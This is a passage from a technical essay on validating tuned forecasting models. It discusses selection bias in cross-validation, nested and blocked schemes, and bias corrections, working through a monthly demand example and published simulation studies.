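*Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis, 2018) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of curved functions. The argument does not require the months to be independent of each other, so it applies to forward validation as well as to shuffled folds. If the company picks a setting that isn't the best one, the gap between the score and the chosen model's true error is even wider.

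The bias shrinks when one setting is clearly better than the rest, because noise then rarely changes which one is chosen. Decision analysts call this bias the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper of that name, give the expected disappointment from choosing the best-looking of three options. It is 0.85 standard deviations of the noise when the options are equally good, 0.54 when their true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. Hyperparameter settings tend to resemble the first case, since models with five and six lags usually forecast about equally well.

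A score that is too low does not necessarily mean that the company chose badly. In the example with 20 equal settings, the bias was 0.093, but the choice did no harm because every setting was equally good. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore distinguish the gap between validation and true error from overtuning, in which the search moves from one setting to another with a better validation score but a worse true error. They reanalysed large collections of published tuning runs, leaving out those in which tuning had barely improved the test score at any stage. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, but in about 10% the search ended on a setting that was worse than the first one tried. Noisy scores can therefore harm both the error estimate and the model, but they usually harm the estimate more. Cawley and Talbot (2010),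 in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, argue that low variance in the scores matters at least as much as low bias when choosing a setting.

### Tuning as part of the training algorithm

Varma and Simon define a training algorithm as anything that takes a dataset and returns a single, well-defined model. By this definition, the algorithm includes the search for the best number of lags as well as the least-squares fit. Cross-validation gives a fair estimate only if the whole algorithm runs again on each training set. When the algorithm includes an inner loop, the result is nested cross-validation. Tsamardinos and colleagues likewise describe nested cross-validation as ordinary cross-validation of a procedure that tunes itself.

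To see why this removes the bias, let J be the setting that wins in the inner loop. Its inner score is μ_J plus some noise, and the noise tends to be negative because a low score is what made J the winner. Its outer score is μ_J plus noise from different months, which had no influence on the choice. If that noise averages zero whichever setting wins, then

E[outer score | J] = μ_J

In the example with 20 equal settings, the winner's inner score averages 0.907 and its outer score averages 1.00. If the settings differ and the inner loop sometimes picks a poor one, the outer score includes the extra error from that choice. The company needs a score that includes this error because it will choose its final model by the same method and may also pick a poor setting.

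### The opposite bias from smaller training sets

Nesting does not remove the pessimistic bias caused by smaller training sets. Varma and Simon call this kind of error "inherent bias" because it exists even without tuning, and they add it to the selection bias to get the total bias.

The two can be similar in size in the demand example. In textbook linear regression with p inputs and n rows, the expected squared error on new rows is the noise variance multiplied by a factor of about 1 + (p + 1)/n. The outer training sets of 60 to 108 months leave a twelve-lag model with 48 to 96 usable rows, and the factor averages 1.19 over the five folds. The final model has 108 usable rows and a factor of 1.12, so an outer score for this model would be about 6% too high.

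The flat score comes from training sets of the same sizes, so it has this bias too. Together with the 9% selection bias calculated above, this would make the flat score about 3% too low, which is closer to the truth than the nested score. With 100 settings instead of ten, it would be about 9% too low. A flat score can be roughly right when the two errors cancel, but the company cannot know whether they do. Tsamardinos and colleagues likewise say that nobody can tell in advance which bias will be larger, though they expect the score to be too optimistic when the dataset is small and the list of settings is long. If demand is stable, the company at least knows the direction of the nested score's error, and it can reduce that error by starting the outer tests later, though this leaves fewer test months.

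### What the argument assumes

The equation for the outer score assumes that the outer data are independent of the choice of setting and come from the same process as the data on which the company will use the model. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, states both as conditions for an unbiased estimate. It also includes a third condition, that the test points are independent of one another, which affects the noise in the average but not its bias.

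Standard cross-validation ignores dependence between observations, as *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) notes, so shuffling the months of a time series breaks the first assumption. Forward splits largely solve this problem. Month 61 still resembles month 60, but the first month of real use will resemble the last month of data in the same way, so the test reproduces the dependence the company will face.

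The assumption that all the data come from a single process is harder to satisfy, because the outer blocks in the worked example cover years six to ten and the company will use the model in year eleven.

### Redesign after seeing the outer scores

The outer score also stops being independent of the choice if the modeller uses it to choose between designs. Suppose the nested score is disappointing, so the company adds weather data and runs the whole procedure again, then tries a different type of model. If it keeps the design with the best outer score after five such attempts, it has used the outer months to choose among five candidates. With the same noise and correlation as before, the winning outer score would be about 7% too low if the five designs were equally good. Another layer of nesting would help only if a program could repeat the redesign.

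Varma and Simon found test data used for tuning in the paper that introduced one of the classifiers they studied. The classifier's developers had chosen a setting by looking at cross-validation and test errors together, which made the test set part of the training. Cawley and Talbot warn of a less obvious version of this mistake, in which researchers choose the hyperparameters in a "preliminary study" on all the data and then split the data for testing. The chosen settings then partly reflect the rows used for testing.

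The practical effect is less clear. Schneider and colleagues cite a large study by Roelofs and others (2019) of competitions on Kaggle, a website where many teams submit predictions for the same test set. The study found little evidence of substantial harm from reusing the test data. But those test sets are usually far larger than 60 months, and the calculation above suggests that reuse is dangerous mainly when the scores are noisy.

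The company can limit the damage by writing down every design it tries and by keeping the last year of data out of all comparisons until it has chosen a design. Forecasters also have an advantage over most other modellers, because new data keep arriving. A year after the company fixes its design, it will have twelve months of test data that could not have influenced any choice.

### The Tibshirani correction

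Nesting took 246 fits in the worked example, against 51 for flat cross-validation. Several statisticians have tried to get an honest estimate from the flat fits alone. Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, treat each fold as a small dataset in which to watch selection at work. Let eₖ(θ) be the average loss of setting θ in fold k, θ̂ the overall winner, θ̂ₖ the setting that does best in fold k alone, and F the number of folds. The estimated bias is

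(1/F) Σₖ [eₖ(θ̂) − eₖ(θ̂ₖ)]

and the modeller adds it to the flat score. If the overall winner has losses of 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0 in five folds, its flat score is 1.00. If the lowest losses in those folds are 0.9, 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, they average 0.90. The estimated bias is 0.10 and the corrected score is 1.10.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani applied the correction to gene-expression data from 128 tissue samples, half of which they kept for testing. The flat error was 4.7%, the corrected error was 7.4%, and the error on the test half was 8%. In simulations the correction was often too large. One simulation used 40 rows, 1,000 inputs of pure noise and ten folds. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each row by its most similar training rows, had a flat error of 43.0% and a corrected error of 57.7%, while the true error was 50%.

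The noise model used earlier explains this overshoot. Each fold holds 1/F of the rows, so if folds are independent, its scores are √F times as noisy as the overall scores, and luck improves the best score in a fold by more than it improves the best overall score. If all settings are equally good, the correction is on average √F − 1 times the bias it is meant to remove. This ratio is 1 for four folds, so the correction is right on average, but it is 1.24 for five folds and 2.16 for ten. In the nearest-neighbour simulation, the ratio was 1.3 with five folds and 2.1 with ten.

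Tsamardinos and colleagues describe an extreme case, leave-one-out cross-validation of a classifier with many candidate settings. For each row, at least one setting will probably be correct, so the estimated bias equals the flat error and the correction doubles it. A flat error of 70% would become 140%. In their simulations the correction was too small with 20 or 40 rows, too large with 60 to 100, and consistently too large with 500 or more. They advise against using the correction. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018), which proposes two further corrections, also notes that this one can make the estimate too pessimistic.

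### The bootstrap correction

Tsamardinos and colleagues propose a different method, bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation (BBC-CV). It starts from a table with one row for each observation and one column for each setting. Each cell holds the setting's prediction for that observation, made by a model that was not trained on it. Flat cross-validation has already produced all of these predictions.

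1. Draw rows from the table at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many rows as the table. On average it will contain about 63% of the original rows, some of them more than once.
2. Find the setting with the lowest average loss on the drawn rows.
3. Record the average loss of that setting on the rows left out of the draw.
4. Repeat several hundred times and average the recorded losses.

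Each repetition uses one group of rows to choose the setting and another to measure its error, which mirrors the split between inner and outer loops. The method reuses the existing models, so it needs no additional fits.

Tsamardinos and colleagues compared BBC-CV with nesting on simulated predictions for 20 to 1,000 rows and 50 to 2,000 settings. Flat cross-validation overstated accuracy by up to 17 percentage points, while nested cross-validation was almost unbiased. BBC-CV was slightly pessimistic. Its bias differed from that of nesting by 1.3 points on average and by 3.4 points at worst, with 20 rows. In tests on nine datasets with 610 settings, both methods had low bias. They conclude that practitioners should replace nested cross-validation with BBC-CV, which needs less computation. This seems defensible for data without time order, at least for classification, which is all they tested.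 Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues (2024) add in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* that the approximation is valid only for a list of settings fixed in advance, and that it is unclear what happens when earlier scores determine which settings a search tries next.

### Whether the corrections work for time series

Neither correction comes with a justification for dependent data. Tibshirani and Tibshirani assume independent rows from one distribution, and even then they prove only that the flat score is too optimistic on average in classification problems where the inputs carry no information. Their correction relies on different settings scoring best in different folds by chance. If a two-year boom suits models with few lags, the same setting may score best in all the neighbouring folds. The estimated bias is then zero, even though the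 setting was chosen because of a temporary boom.

BBC-CV has a similar weakness because it draws rows one at a time. According to *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, this kind of resampling does not suit time series because the draws have to preserve the dependence between observations. If month 50 is in the draw and month 51 is not, a setting that did well in month 50 by luck will probably do well in month 51 for the same reason. The rows left out are then not an independent check, and some of the selection bias remains.

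Drawing whole blocks of months would be a natural fix. Paraschakis and colleagues have a version that resamples entire folds, but they designed it to save computing time and tested it on randomly drawn training rows. With the five yearly blocks of the worked example, an average draw would leave out fewer than two blocks, which is very little data for measuring an error. The company would be accepting these uncertainties to avoid fitting 195 quick regressions. The saving would matter more for a model that takes days to fit, but a single later test period would avoid selection bias without either correction.

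## Theory: what time order does to cross-validation

Forward validation leaves much of a series untested. In the worked example, the company never tests on its first 60 months, and the first of its five models trains on only half the data. Five-fold cross-validation would train each model on 80% of the rows and, across the five models, test on every row, so some statisticians want to use it for forecasting too. Most of its models would train partly on months after their test months, and statisticians disagree about how much harm this does.

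Every forward scheme faces this trade-off. Let α be the share of the series in the smallest training set and β the share that is tested at least once. Li proves that α + β ≤ 1 whenever all training months precede the test months. The model for the earliest test month can train only on the months before it, and those months are never tested, so the two shares cannot add up to more than 1. In the worked example both are 0.5. Five-fold cross-validation reaches 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8, which by Li's theorem is possible only because it trains on data later than a test month.

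### The case for ordinary k-fold

Burman and Nolan (1992), in *Data-Dependent Estimation of Prediction Functions*, argued that cross-validation "works, unaltered" for observations with a martingale-like structure, which roughly means that each new shock averages zero whatever happened before it. For a stationary Markov process, in which the next value depends on the past only through the current one, they used cross-validation to choose the forecasting function from a collection of splines, which are smooth curves made of joined polynomials. They proved that this choice is asymptotically optimal, so with a long enough series it does about as well as the best curve in the collection.

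In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) extended the argument to the models that forecasters use. They conclude that standard k-fold is valid for purely autoregressive models, whose only inputs are lags of the series itself, provided that the models' errors are uncorrelated. The errors are uncorrelated, for example, when a model contains all the lags that matter, even if it also contains some that don't. In their simulations and a real-world example, k-fold compared favourably with testing on the end of the series and with a form of cross-validation that deletes the training rows closest to the test rows.

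We can see why the claim is plausible by writing demand in month t as yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, where μₜ is the part that past demand predicts and εₜ is the shock. The rows around month 50 share most of their inputs with the row for month 50, but a forecaster using only past data would have those shared inputs too. The overlap gives the model an unfair advantage only if the neighbouring rows contain information about the shock ε₅₀. If shocks are unrelated from month to month, the fact that demand in month 51 was higher than its own lags predicted doesn't help the model predict ε₅₀.

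The proof works with squared loss. Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, recounts it for the leave-one-out case. Let μ̃ᵢ be the forecast for row i from a model fitted without that row, and σ² the variance of the shocks. The argument starts from the formula

expected score = σ² + (1/T) Σᵢ E(μᵢ − μ̃ᵢ)²

where T is the number of rows. Every setting has the same σ², so the setting with the lowest expected score is the one whose forecasts lie closest to the predictable part of demand. The proof then splits the last term into the variance of the forecasts and their squared bias. Correlated errors would add covariances to the variance, because errors in neighbouring training rows would reinforce each other instead of averaging out. With uncorrelated errors those covariances vanish, and the score behaves as it would with independent rows.

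The condition on the errors is easy to break. A model with too few lags leaves part of the pattern in its errors, and *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that cross-validation then understates the true error. According to *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023), the same failure occurs whenever a regression is only the best linear approximation to a more complicated process, as most regressions on business data are. *lassopack* (2019), a paper on a package for penalised regression, concludes that k-fold suits autoregressions with too many lags better than ones with too few, as long as nothing else is badly wrong with them.

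*CVar*, a function by Caceres and Hyndman in the R package forecast, returns a Ljung-Box test with the k-fold score. The test checks whether a model's errors are correlated across time, by default up to 24 lags. Caceres and Hyndman advise against using the score if the test finds significant correlation, but this advice is hard to follow during tuning. Suppose the company compares a one-lag model with a twelve-lag model, and twelve lags are needed. The one-lag model will probably fail the test, and its score may look better than it should. But a regression with two coefficients can learn little from nearby rows, so the score may understate the error only slightly. The risk is greater with a flexible model that leaves correlated errors.

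### Lusompa's objection

Lusompa, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, replied in December 2025 that the formula at the start of the proof is generally wrong for time series, even when the shocks are martingale-like. The leave-one-out error for row i is yᵢ − μ̃ᵢ, or μᵢ + εᵢ − μ̃ᵢ. Squaring it gives

(yᵢ − μ̃ᵢ)² = εᵢ² + 2(μᵢ − μ̃ᵢ)εᵢ + (μᵢ − μ̃ᵢ)²

On average the first term is σ², and μᵢεᵢ is zero because the shock is unrelated to the predictable part. That leaves

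expected squared error = σ² + E(μᵢ − μ̃ᵢ)² − 2E(μ̃ᵢεᵢ)

The last term is the average product of the fitted value for the left-out row and that row's shock. It is zero when rows are independent, because a model fitted to the other rows cannot depend on the left-out row's shock. Burman and Nolan assume that the formula without this term holds exactly, and Bergmeir and colleagues assume that it holds approximately.

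In a time series it can. Lusompa takes the simplest autoregression, yᵢ = ρyᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ, and lets the company fit the correct model. The coefficient estimated without row i is

β̃ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ yⱼ₋₁yⱼ / Σⱼ≠ᵢ yⱼ₋₁²

and the fitted value is yᵢ₋₁β̃. Leaving out row i removes yᵢ as a target, but yᵢ is also the input in row i + 1. The shock raises or lowers yᵢ, passes into yᵢ₊₁ through ρ, and fades over the following months, all of which remain in the training set. So β̃ depends on εᵢ, and nothing forces their average product to be zero.

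An example with three rows shows the effect exactly. Let ρ = 0.5 and y₀ = 1, and let each shock be +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first row is for predicting y₁ from y₀, the second for y₂ from y₁, and the third for y₃ from y₂. The company leaves out the first row and fits the coefficient on the other two.

| Left-out shock ε₁ | Next shock ε₂ | Fitted value for row 1, averaged over ε₃ | Fitted value × ε₁ |
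|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.782 | 0.782 |
| +1 | −1 | −0.149 | −0.149 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.115 | 0.115 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.776 | −0.776 |

The products average −0.007 instead of zero. Subtracting twice this average raises the row's expected squared error 0.013 above the formula's value. The shock variance is 1, so the bias is small even with two training rows.

The term is zero for the last row of the series, since there are no later rows for its shock to affect. It would also be zero if the inputs were unrelated to every past and future shock, as when an ice-cream maker forecasts demand from the temperature alone. Lusompa considers this unrealistic for most time series, which usually need lags. The bias disappears in large samples, as β̃ converges to a constant. In small samples, the bias can differ between candidate models and so change which one is selected.

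Lusompa doesn't give the size of the bias, but a rough calculation suggests that it is small when the model is correct. The error in the estimated coefficient, β̃ − ρ, equals Σ yⱼ₋₁εⱼ / Σ yⱼ₋₁², again without row i. If the denominator were fixed, the term that causes the bias would vanish, because in every product of εᵢ and εⱼ the later shock averages zero whatever came before it. The term is nonzero only because the denominator depends on that shock, and this effect shrinks at least as fast as 1/T². The estimation error that separates good settings from bad ones shrinks only as 1/T. With 108 rows, the bias is probably a few per cent of that estimation error or less, unless demand behaves almost like a random walk or the model has very many lags for its data.

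The claim that cross-validation works "unaltered" is too strong for short series, but the bias Lusompa describes would be a weak reason on its own to give up k-fold. Correlated errors and changes over time look like bigger problems.

### Blocks and gaps

The usual way to handle correlated errors is to leave a gap between the training and test rows. Each line in the drawing below shows one round of cross-validation on a series of 20 rows. T marks a test row, o marks a training row, and - marks a row that the round leaves out.

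```
Shuffled k-fold    o T o o o T o o o o T o o o T o o o T o    15 training rows
Blocked k-fold     o o o o o T T T T T o o o o o o o o o o    15
h-block, h = 3     o o o o - - - T - - - o o o o o o o o o    13
hv-block, h = 3    o o - - - T T T T T - - - o o o o o o o     9
Forward            o o o o o T T T T T - - - - - - - - - -     5
```

Blocked cross-validation discards no data. Its folds are as large as those of shuffled k-fold, but only the rows near the edges of a held-out fold are close in time to training rows.

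Burman, Chow and Nolan (1994) proposed the h-block method, which removes a block of 2h + 1 rows from the training data and tests only on the middle one. Pellegrino (2020), in *Selecting Time-Series Hyperparameters with the Artificial Jackknife*, objects that the fixed distance wastes a large share of the observations, which does the most harm when the series is short. The method also needs about one model fit per row for every hyperparameter setting. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* describes a similar scheme and notes that it reduces to ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation when the gap is zero.

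Racine's hv-block method (2000) tests on a longer middle block of 2v + 1 rows (v = 2 in the drawing) and still removes h rows on each side. Racine proposed the method as a consistent way to select a model, meaning that the probability of picking the right one approaches 1 as the series grows.

One can also keep the shuffled folds and delete every training row within h rows of any test row. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares (2021), in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, call this modified cross-validation and note that it removes a considerable number of observations. With h = 3, it would remove all fifteen training rows from the shuffled line in the drawing.

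Li shows why the distance between a test row and later training rows matters. Suppose that no loss exceeds M, and let b(d) measure how strongly the past and future of the series depend on each other when d steps separate them. If the nearest later training row is d steps from the test row, the average loss there differs by at most 2M·b(d) from what it would be if the later training rows were unrelated to the past. The bound doesn't depend on how many later rows there are. If the dependence fades exponentially, a gap several times as long as the memory of the series makes the remaining harm negligible.

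Li uses 3,000 rows of pure noise to show how overlapping targets can inflate cross-validation scores. Each target is the sum of the next 20 random returns, so neighbouring targets overlap even though the returns are unpredictable. The model copies the target of the training row with the most similar inputs. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes should be zero, but it was 0.34 with no gap around the test row. Excluding two rows on each side reduced it to 0.13, excluding eight reduced it to 0.02, and excluding fourteen reduced it to zero.

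Blocking alone did nearly as well in the same experiment. Shuffled five-fold cross-validation gave a correlation of 0.32, while five unbroken blocks gave 0.004, though both trained on the same amount of later data. Each block had 600 rows, so only about 5% of the test rows were within 20 rows of a training row. Blocking would help the company much less, because half the test months in a twelve-month block lie within three months of a training month.

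Adding a gap would greatly reduce the training data for the demand series. If the company removes a year on each side of a one-year test block, to match its twelve lags, each interior block takes up 36 of the 108 usable rows and leaves 72 for training. By the regression formula used earlier, a twelve-lag model fitted to 72 rows has an expected squared error about 5% above that of the final model, compared with about 1% for blocks without gaps. A shorter gap would leave more rows for training but remove less of the dependence. When the dependence lasts about as long as a block, any gap long enough to remove it leaves too little training data.

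### When the level changes over time

Blocks and gaps deal with dependence but not with a process that changes over time, which Li treats as a separate failure. The shocks in a series can be independent while their average drifts. Neighbouring rows then leak nothing about each other's shocks, but training data from both sides of the test block still reveal the level in between.

Suppose demand rises by one unit a month, from 101 in month 1 to 220 in month 120, and the test block is months 61 to 72. A simple model forecasts demand in the block as the average demand in the nearest training months.

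| Training months averaged | Forecast level | True average | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49–60 | 154.5 | 166.5 | −12 |
| 49–60 and 73–84 | 166.5 | 166.5 | 0 |
| 46–57 and 76–87 | 166.5 | 166.5 | 0 |

When the training data includes months on both sides of the test block, the model interpolates, and the low months before the block cancel out the high months after it. A forecast made at month 60 has to extrapolate and is twelve units too low. Leaving a three-month gap on each side of the block, as in the last row of the table, does not change the overly optimistic result. In forward validation, the same gap would make the forecast fifteen units too low.

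A steady trend is easy to add to a model, but adding one doesn't solve the problem when the level moves randomly. Suppose the level changes by a random step with variance s² each month, and the company can observe it exactly in every training month. The best estimate using data from both sides of the gap is a straight line between the levels in months 60 and 73, and its squared error averages 2.3s² over the twelve months between them. The best forecast from month 60 alone is that the level will stay where it is, and its squared error averages 6.5s² over the same months. For month 72, the expected squared errors are 0.9s² and 12s², respectively. No choice of model closes this gap in accuracy, because the two-sided test gives the model information that the forecaster will never have.

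How much this affects a real test depends on the inputs. In the worked example, the company forecasts one month ahead from actual recent demand, so its lagged inputs already track much of the drift, and data from after the block add less. The effect is larger at long horizons and for tree-based models that include the date as an input, since these can learn the level of the surrounding months directly. Lag models can be affected too. If demand became more persistent during a two-year boom, training on both ends of the boom would fit the coefficients to a pattern that a forecaster at its start could not have known.

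Forecasters have no data from the future, and a test reproduces this constraint only if the model is trained on the past. Training on later data tests a different question, which Li phrases as "could this model family have fitted that era".

### What forward validation gets wrong

Forward validation pays for its realism with short training sets, which increase the pessimistic bias described in the previous section. With m equal test blocks and an expanding window, Li shows that the average training set contains a share of the series equal to

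1 − β(m + 1)/(2m)

In the worked example this is 1 − 0.5 × 6/10 = 0.7, or 84 of the 120 months.

The table below shows what the company gains and loses by starting its tests later. The figures come from applying the regression formula and the noise calculation from the previous section to a twelve-lag model, assuming stable demand and independent losses. Both percentages are relative to the true squared error.

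| First test month | Test months | Pessimistic bias | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 | 60 | 6% | 18% |
| 85 | 36 | 3% | 24% |
| 109 | 12 | 1% | 41% |

Li proves that no forward scheme of this kind can reduce both bias and noise to zero at once. Here the noise is much larger than the bias, so starting at month 61 is the better choice even though its bias is the highest. For stationary data, Staněk (2021), in *Optimal Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation Under Stationarity*, proposes an estimator that also uses a model's performance on its training data, and finds that it has lower variance than the usual forward estimate.

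The other weakness is that the test months may be unrepresentative. Suppose the average loss was 100 in the tested half of the series and could have been either 100 or 120 in the other half. The average over the whole series is then either 100 or 110, so any single figure the company reports will be wrong by at least 5 in one of the two cases. Li's general bound is (1 − β)Δ/2, where β is the tested share of the series and Δ is the difference between the two possible losses in the untested part. More test months from the same period can't reduce this error, and next year's loss may differ from both halves. Li's example is a trading model that is tuned at the end of a rising market and fails when the market falls.

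This is a point in favour of two-sided splits. If the only recession in the company's data came in year three, none of the five forward test blocks includes it, but blocked cross-validation tests on it. The result can warn the company that, for example, errors doubled when customers cut their orders, though it is not strictly a forecast error because the model also trained on the recovery.

Pellegrino notes that a forward error can be too low or too high depending on the periods used, and suggests a compromise. The modeller makes many copies of the series and replaces a different set of observations in each with missing values, instead of deleting months. The modeller then runs an expanding-window test on every copy and averages the errors. The copies keep the original time order, and in Pellegrino's simulations the average was usually less variable than a single forward error. The method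 needs a model that can handle missing values. It reduces the influence of unusual months, but it assumes that the relation between past and future stays the same, so it does not protect against a change in the market.

### What each loop needs

The inner loop has to rank the settings correctly, while the outer loop has to estimate the error accurately, and a validation score can do one without the other. Suppose three settings have true errors of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.20. A score that understates all three by 0.30 is a poor error estimate but still ranks the best setting first. A score that is never wrong by more than 0.03 could be 1.03 for the first setting and 1.02 for the second, which would lead to choosing the wrong one. Cerqueira and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2021 paper. In their experiments, shuffled folds were nearly as good as the best methods for choosing a model,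 although earlier work had found them poor at estimating a model's error.

Two-sided splits therefore have a stronger case in the inner loop. Their main advantage there is more validation data. When the company in the worked example tunes its final model, nine-fold blocked cross-validation validates on 108 months, while the forward splits validate on 24. The training sets are about the same size, with 96 usable rows for the blocked splits and 84 to 102 for the forward ones. If the scores of two settings have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 13% of the true error with 24 validation months and 6% with 108. Many settings differ by less than either figure, so halving the noise should help the company avoid some poor choices.

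The leak preserves the ranking only if it improves all settings' scores about equally, which is most plausible when the settings are similar. A list of ten penalised regressions probably meets this condition, but one that also includes a nearest-neighbour model may not. Li's experiment shows how much such a model can gain from training rows next to the test row, and the inner loop would then tend to select it for that reason. Drift can also distort the ranking. The company needs settings that adapt quickly to a new level, but two-sided folds would favour those that fit the surrounding years closely.

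As mentioned earlier, forward splits in the inner loop favour simple models because some of their training sets are short. Suppose a twelve-lag model has a noise variance of 0.92 and a six-lag model has one of 1.00. By the regression formula, their expected errors are 0.92(1 + 13/n) and 1 + 7/n, so the twelve-lag model is better only with more than 62 rows. Inner rounds that fit on 40 rows would select the six-lag model even if the final model had 108 rows. Validating only on the last 24 months, as in the worked example, largely avoids this problem but gives the noisier scores just described.

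A leak in the outer loop does more damage than one in the inner loop. If training on future data lowers every outer score by 10%, the company reports an error that is 10% too low, and no later step corrects it. When only the inner loop leaks, as with a missing purge gap, a forward outer loop still measures the chosen model's error correctly. The outer loop should therefore run forwards even when the inner loop does not.

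Blocked inner folds are reasonable for the company if the candidate models are similar, their errors pass a correlation test, and the level of demand has not obviously changed. The company should check these conditions separately within each outer training set.

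## Experiments on data without time order: tuning inside or outside the test loop

Most experiments that isolate the effect of nesting use independent samples, such as patients or simulated tissue samples, and most concern classification rather than numeric forecasting. Shuffled folds are valid for such data, so an experimenter can change only whether the tuning sees the test rows and attribute the difference in scores to that. In a time series, switching from flat to nested cross-validation often also changes the order of the data and the size of the training sets, as in the temporalcv example.

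### Simulated data with nothing to learn

Varma and Simon simulated data like that of the gene-expression studies of their time, which measured thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, and 6,000 features. In the main simulations, every feature was random noise with the same distribution in both classes, so any classifier had a true error of 50%. They generated at least 1,000 datasets for each simulation and checked the true error on 20,000 fresh samples.

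Varma and Simon tuned two classifiers. The first, shrunken centroids, averages the training samples of each class, pulls both averages towards the overall average, and assigns a new sample to the class with the nearer average. They chose its hyperparameter, the strength of the pull, by ten-fold cross-validation. The second, a support vector machine, finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. They chose its two hyperparameters by leave-one-out cross-validation. This classifier used only the three features that differed most between the classes, and they picked these afresh in every training set, so the bias in its score comes from the tuning.

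| Classifier | Data | Flat estimate of error | Nested estimate | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | no signal | 37.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | no signal | 41.7% | not run | 50.0% |
| Support vector machine | signal in 10 features | not reported | 35.3% | 32.0% |

The estimates varied widely around these averages. The flat estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low on 22% of the datasets when the classifier was shrunken centroids, and on 25% when it was the support vector machine. A researcher using the flat estimate on one of those datasets would have reported an error of about 30% or less for a classifier no better than a coin toss.

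According to the paper's abstract, the support vector machine's estimated error was below 30% on 38% of datasets, but the results table gives 22.2%. The table's figure is more believable because it is close to another figure in the table, the 25.3% of datasets with a bias of more than 20 points. Since the true error is 50%, a bias that large is nearly the same as an estimate below 30%.

Only the first row of the table above compares flat and nested estimates on the same data. In that row, the flat estimate of the error was 12.2 points too low, and the nested estimate was 4.2 points too high. Varma and Simon call the nested estimate almost unbiased, which understates a gap of four points.

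### Why the nested estimate was above 50%

Varma and Simon attribute the gap to the size of the training sets. Their outer loop left out one sample at a time, so it tested classifiers trained on 39 samples, while the final classifier was trained on 40. This difference can't explain the gap for data without a signal, because a classifier trained on noise has a true error of 50% however many samples it is trained on.

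But leaving one sample out of a balanced dataset also makes that sample's class the minority in the training set. If the left-out sample belongs to class A, the training set contains 19 samples of A and 20 of B, so a classifier that always predicts the more common class wrongly predicts B. It also misclassifies every sample of class B for the same reason, so its leave-one-out error is 100%.

Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, found that this problem severely distorts error rates only in restricted situations, chiefly small, balanced datasets with little signal. Varma and Simon's simulation fits that description. The shrunken centroids classifier would show a milder form of the effect even if it ignored how common each class is. An average of 19 noisy samples tends to lie slightly farther from a new sample than an average of 20 does,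 so the classifier favours the larger class. With all 6,000 features and no shrinkage, a rough calculation puts the error on the left-out sample at about 62%. Shrinkage weakens the effect by removing many of the features, so 54.2% is a plausible result.

This doesn't contradict Dawid's proof that leave-one-out assessment is unbiased, because he assumed a random sample, whereas Varma and Simon fixed the number of samples in each class at 20. If they had chosen each sample's class by coin toss, the leave-one-out error would have averaged 50%.

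Nesting does not correct the class imbalance created by leaving a sample out of the training set. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, tuned penalised classifiers on random datasets of 50 samples and pooled the predictions from all folds to compute the AUC. With a leave-one-out outer loop, the AUC was consistently below the 0.5 expected from guessing for both of the inner loops they tried. It returned to about 0.5 when they also removed from each training set one random sample of the class opposite to the left-out sample. The imbalance also biases tuning. The predictions of heavily penalised models stay closest to the training average, so leave-one-out lowers their scores most and favours penalties that are too weak.

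The data in the third row of the table contain a signal, so a smaller training set can raise the error. But 3.3 points seems a lot for the loss of one sample in forty, so the imbalance probably contributed there too. Forward validation avoids this fault because the choice of training months doesn't depend on what happens in the test months.

### Feature selection and tuning

Varma and Simon used one sample size. Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, varied it from 20 to 1,000, again with pure noise and two equal classes. Their procedures selected some of 50 features and then tuned a classifier. When both steps used all the data, apparent accuracy was well above 50% for small samples and still above 50% with 1,000. Nested cross-validation and a single held-out test set both gave estimates near 50% at every size.

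Vabalas and colleagues also tested nesting only one step at a time. When they nested only the tuning, accuracy was significantly above 50% at every sample size. When they nested only the feature selection, the support vector machine's accuracy was significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes, while that of logistic regression, a simpler method, was significantly above 50% at just one sample size. A longer list of hyperparameter settings increased the bias under flat cross-validation for the support vector machine but not for logistic regression.

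The flat bias in this experiment therefore came mostly from feature selection, as one might expect when a procedure picks 10 of 50 noise columns. For the company forecasting demand, choosing a penalty once on all 120 months would probably do much less harm than using those months to screen fifty candidate inputs.

Vabalas and colleagues suspected that published research suffers from the same bias. They collected 55 studies that used machine learning to tell autistic from non-autistic people and found a correlation of −0.70 between reported accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Poor validation would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if small studies tended to go unpublished when their results were disappointing.

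### Overfitting the tuning score

Real data usually contain some signal, so chance has less effect on the results. Cawley and Talbot compared two ways of testing a classifier on 13 standard datasets. The classifier was kernel ridge regression, a flexible form of penalised least squares with two hyperparameters. In the first, they tuned it once on all the data and then ran ten-fold cross-validation with the chosen settings. In the second, they tuned it separately inside each fold.

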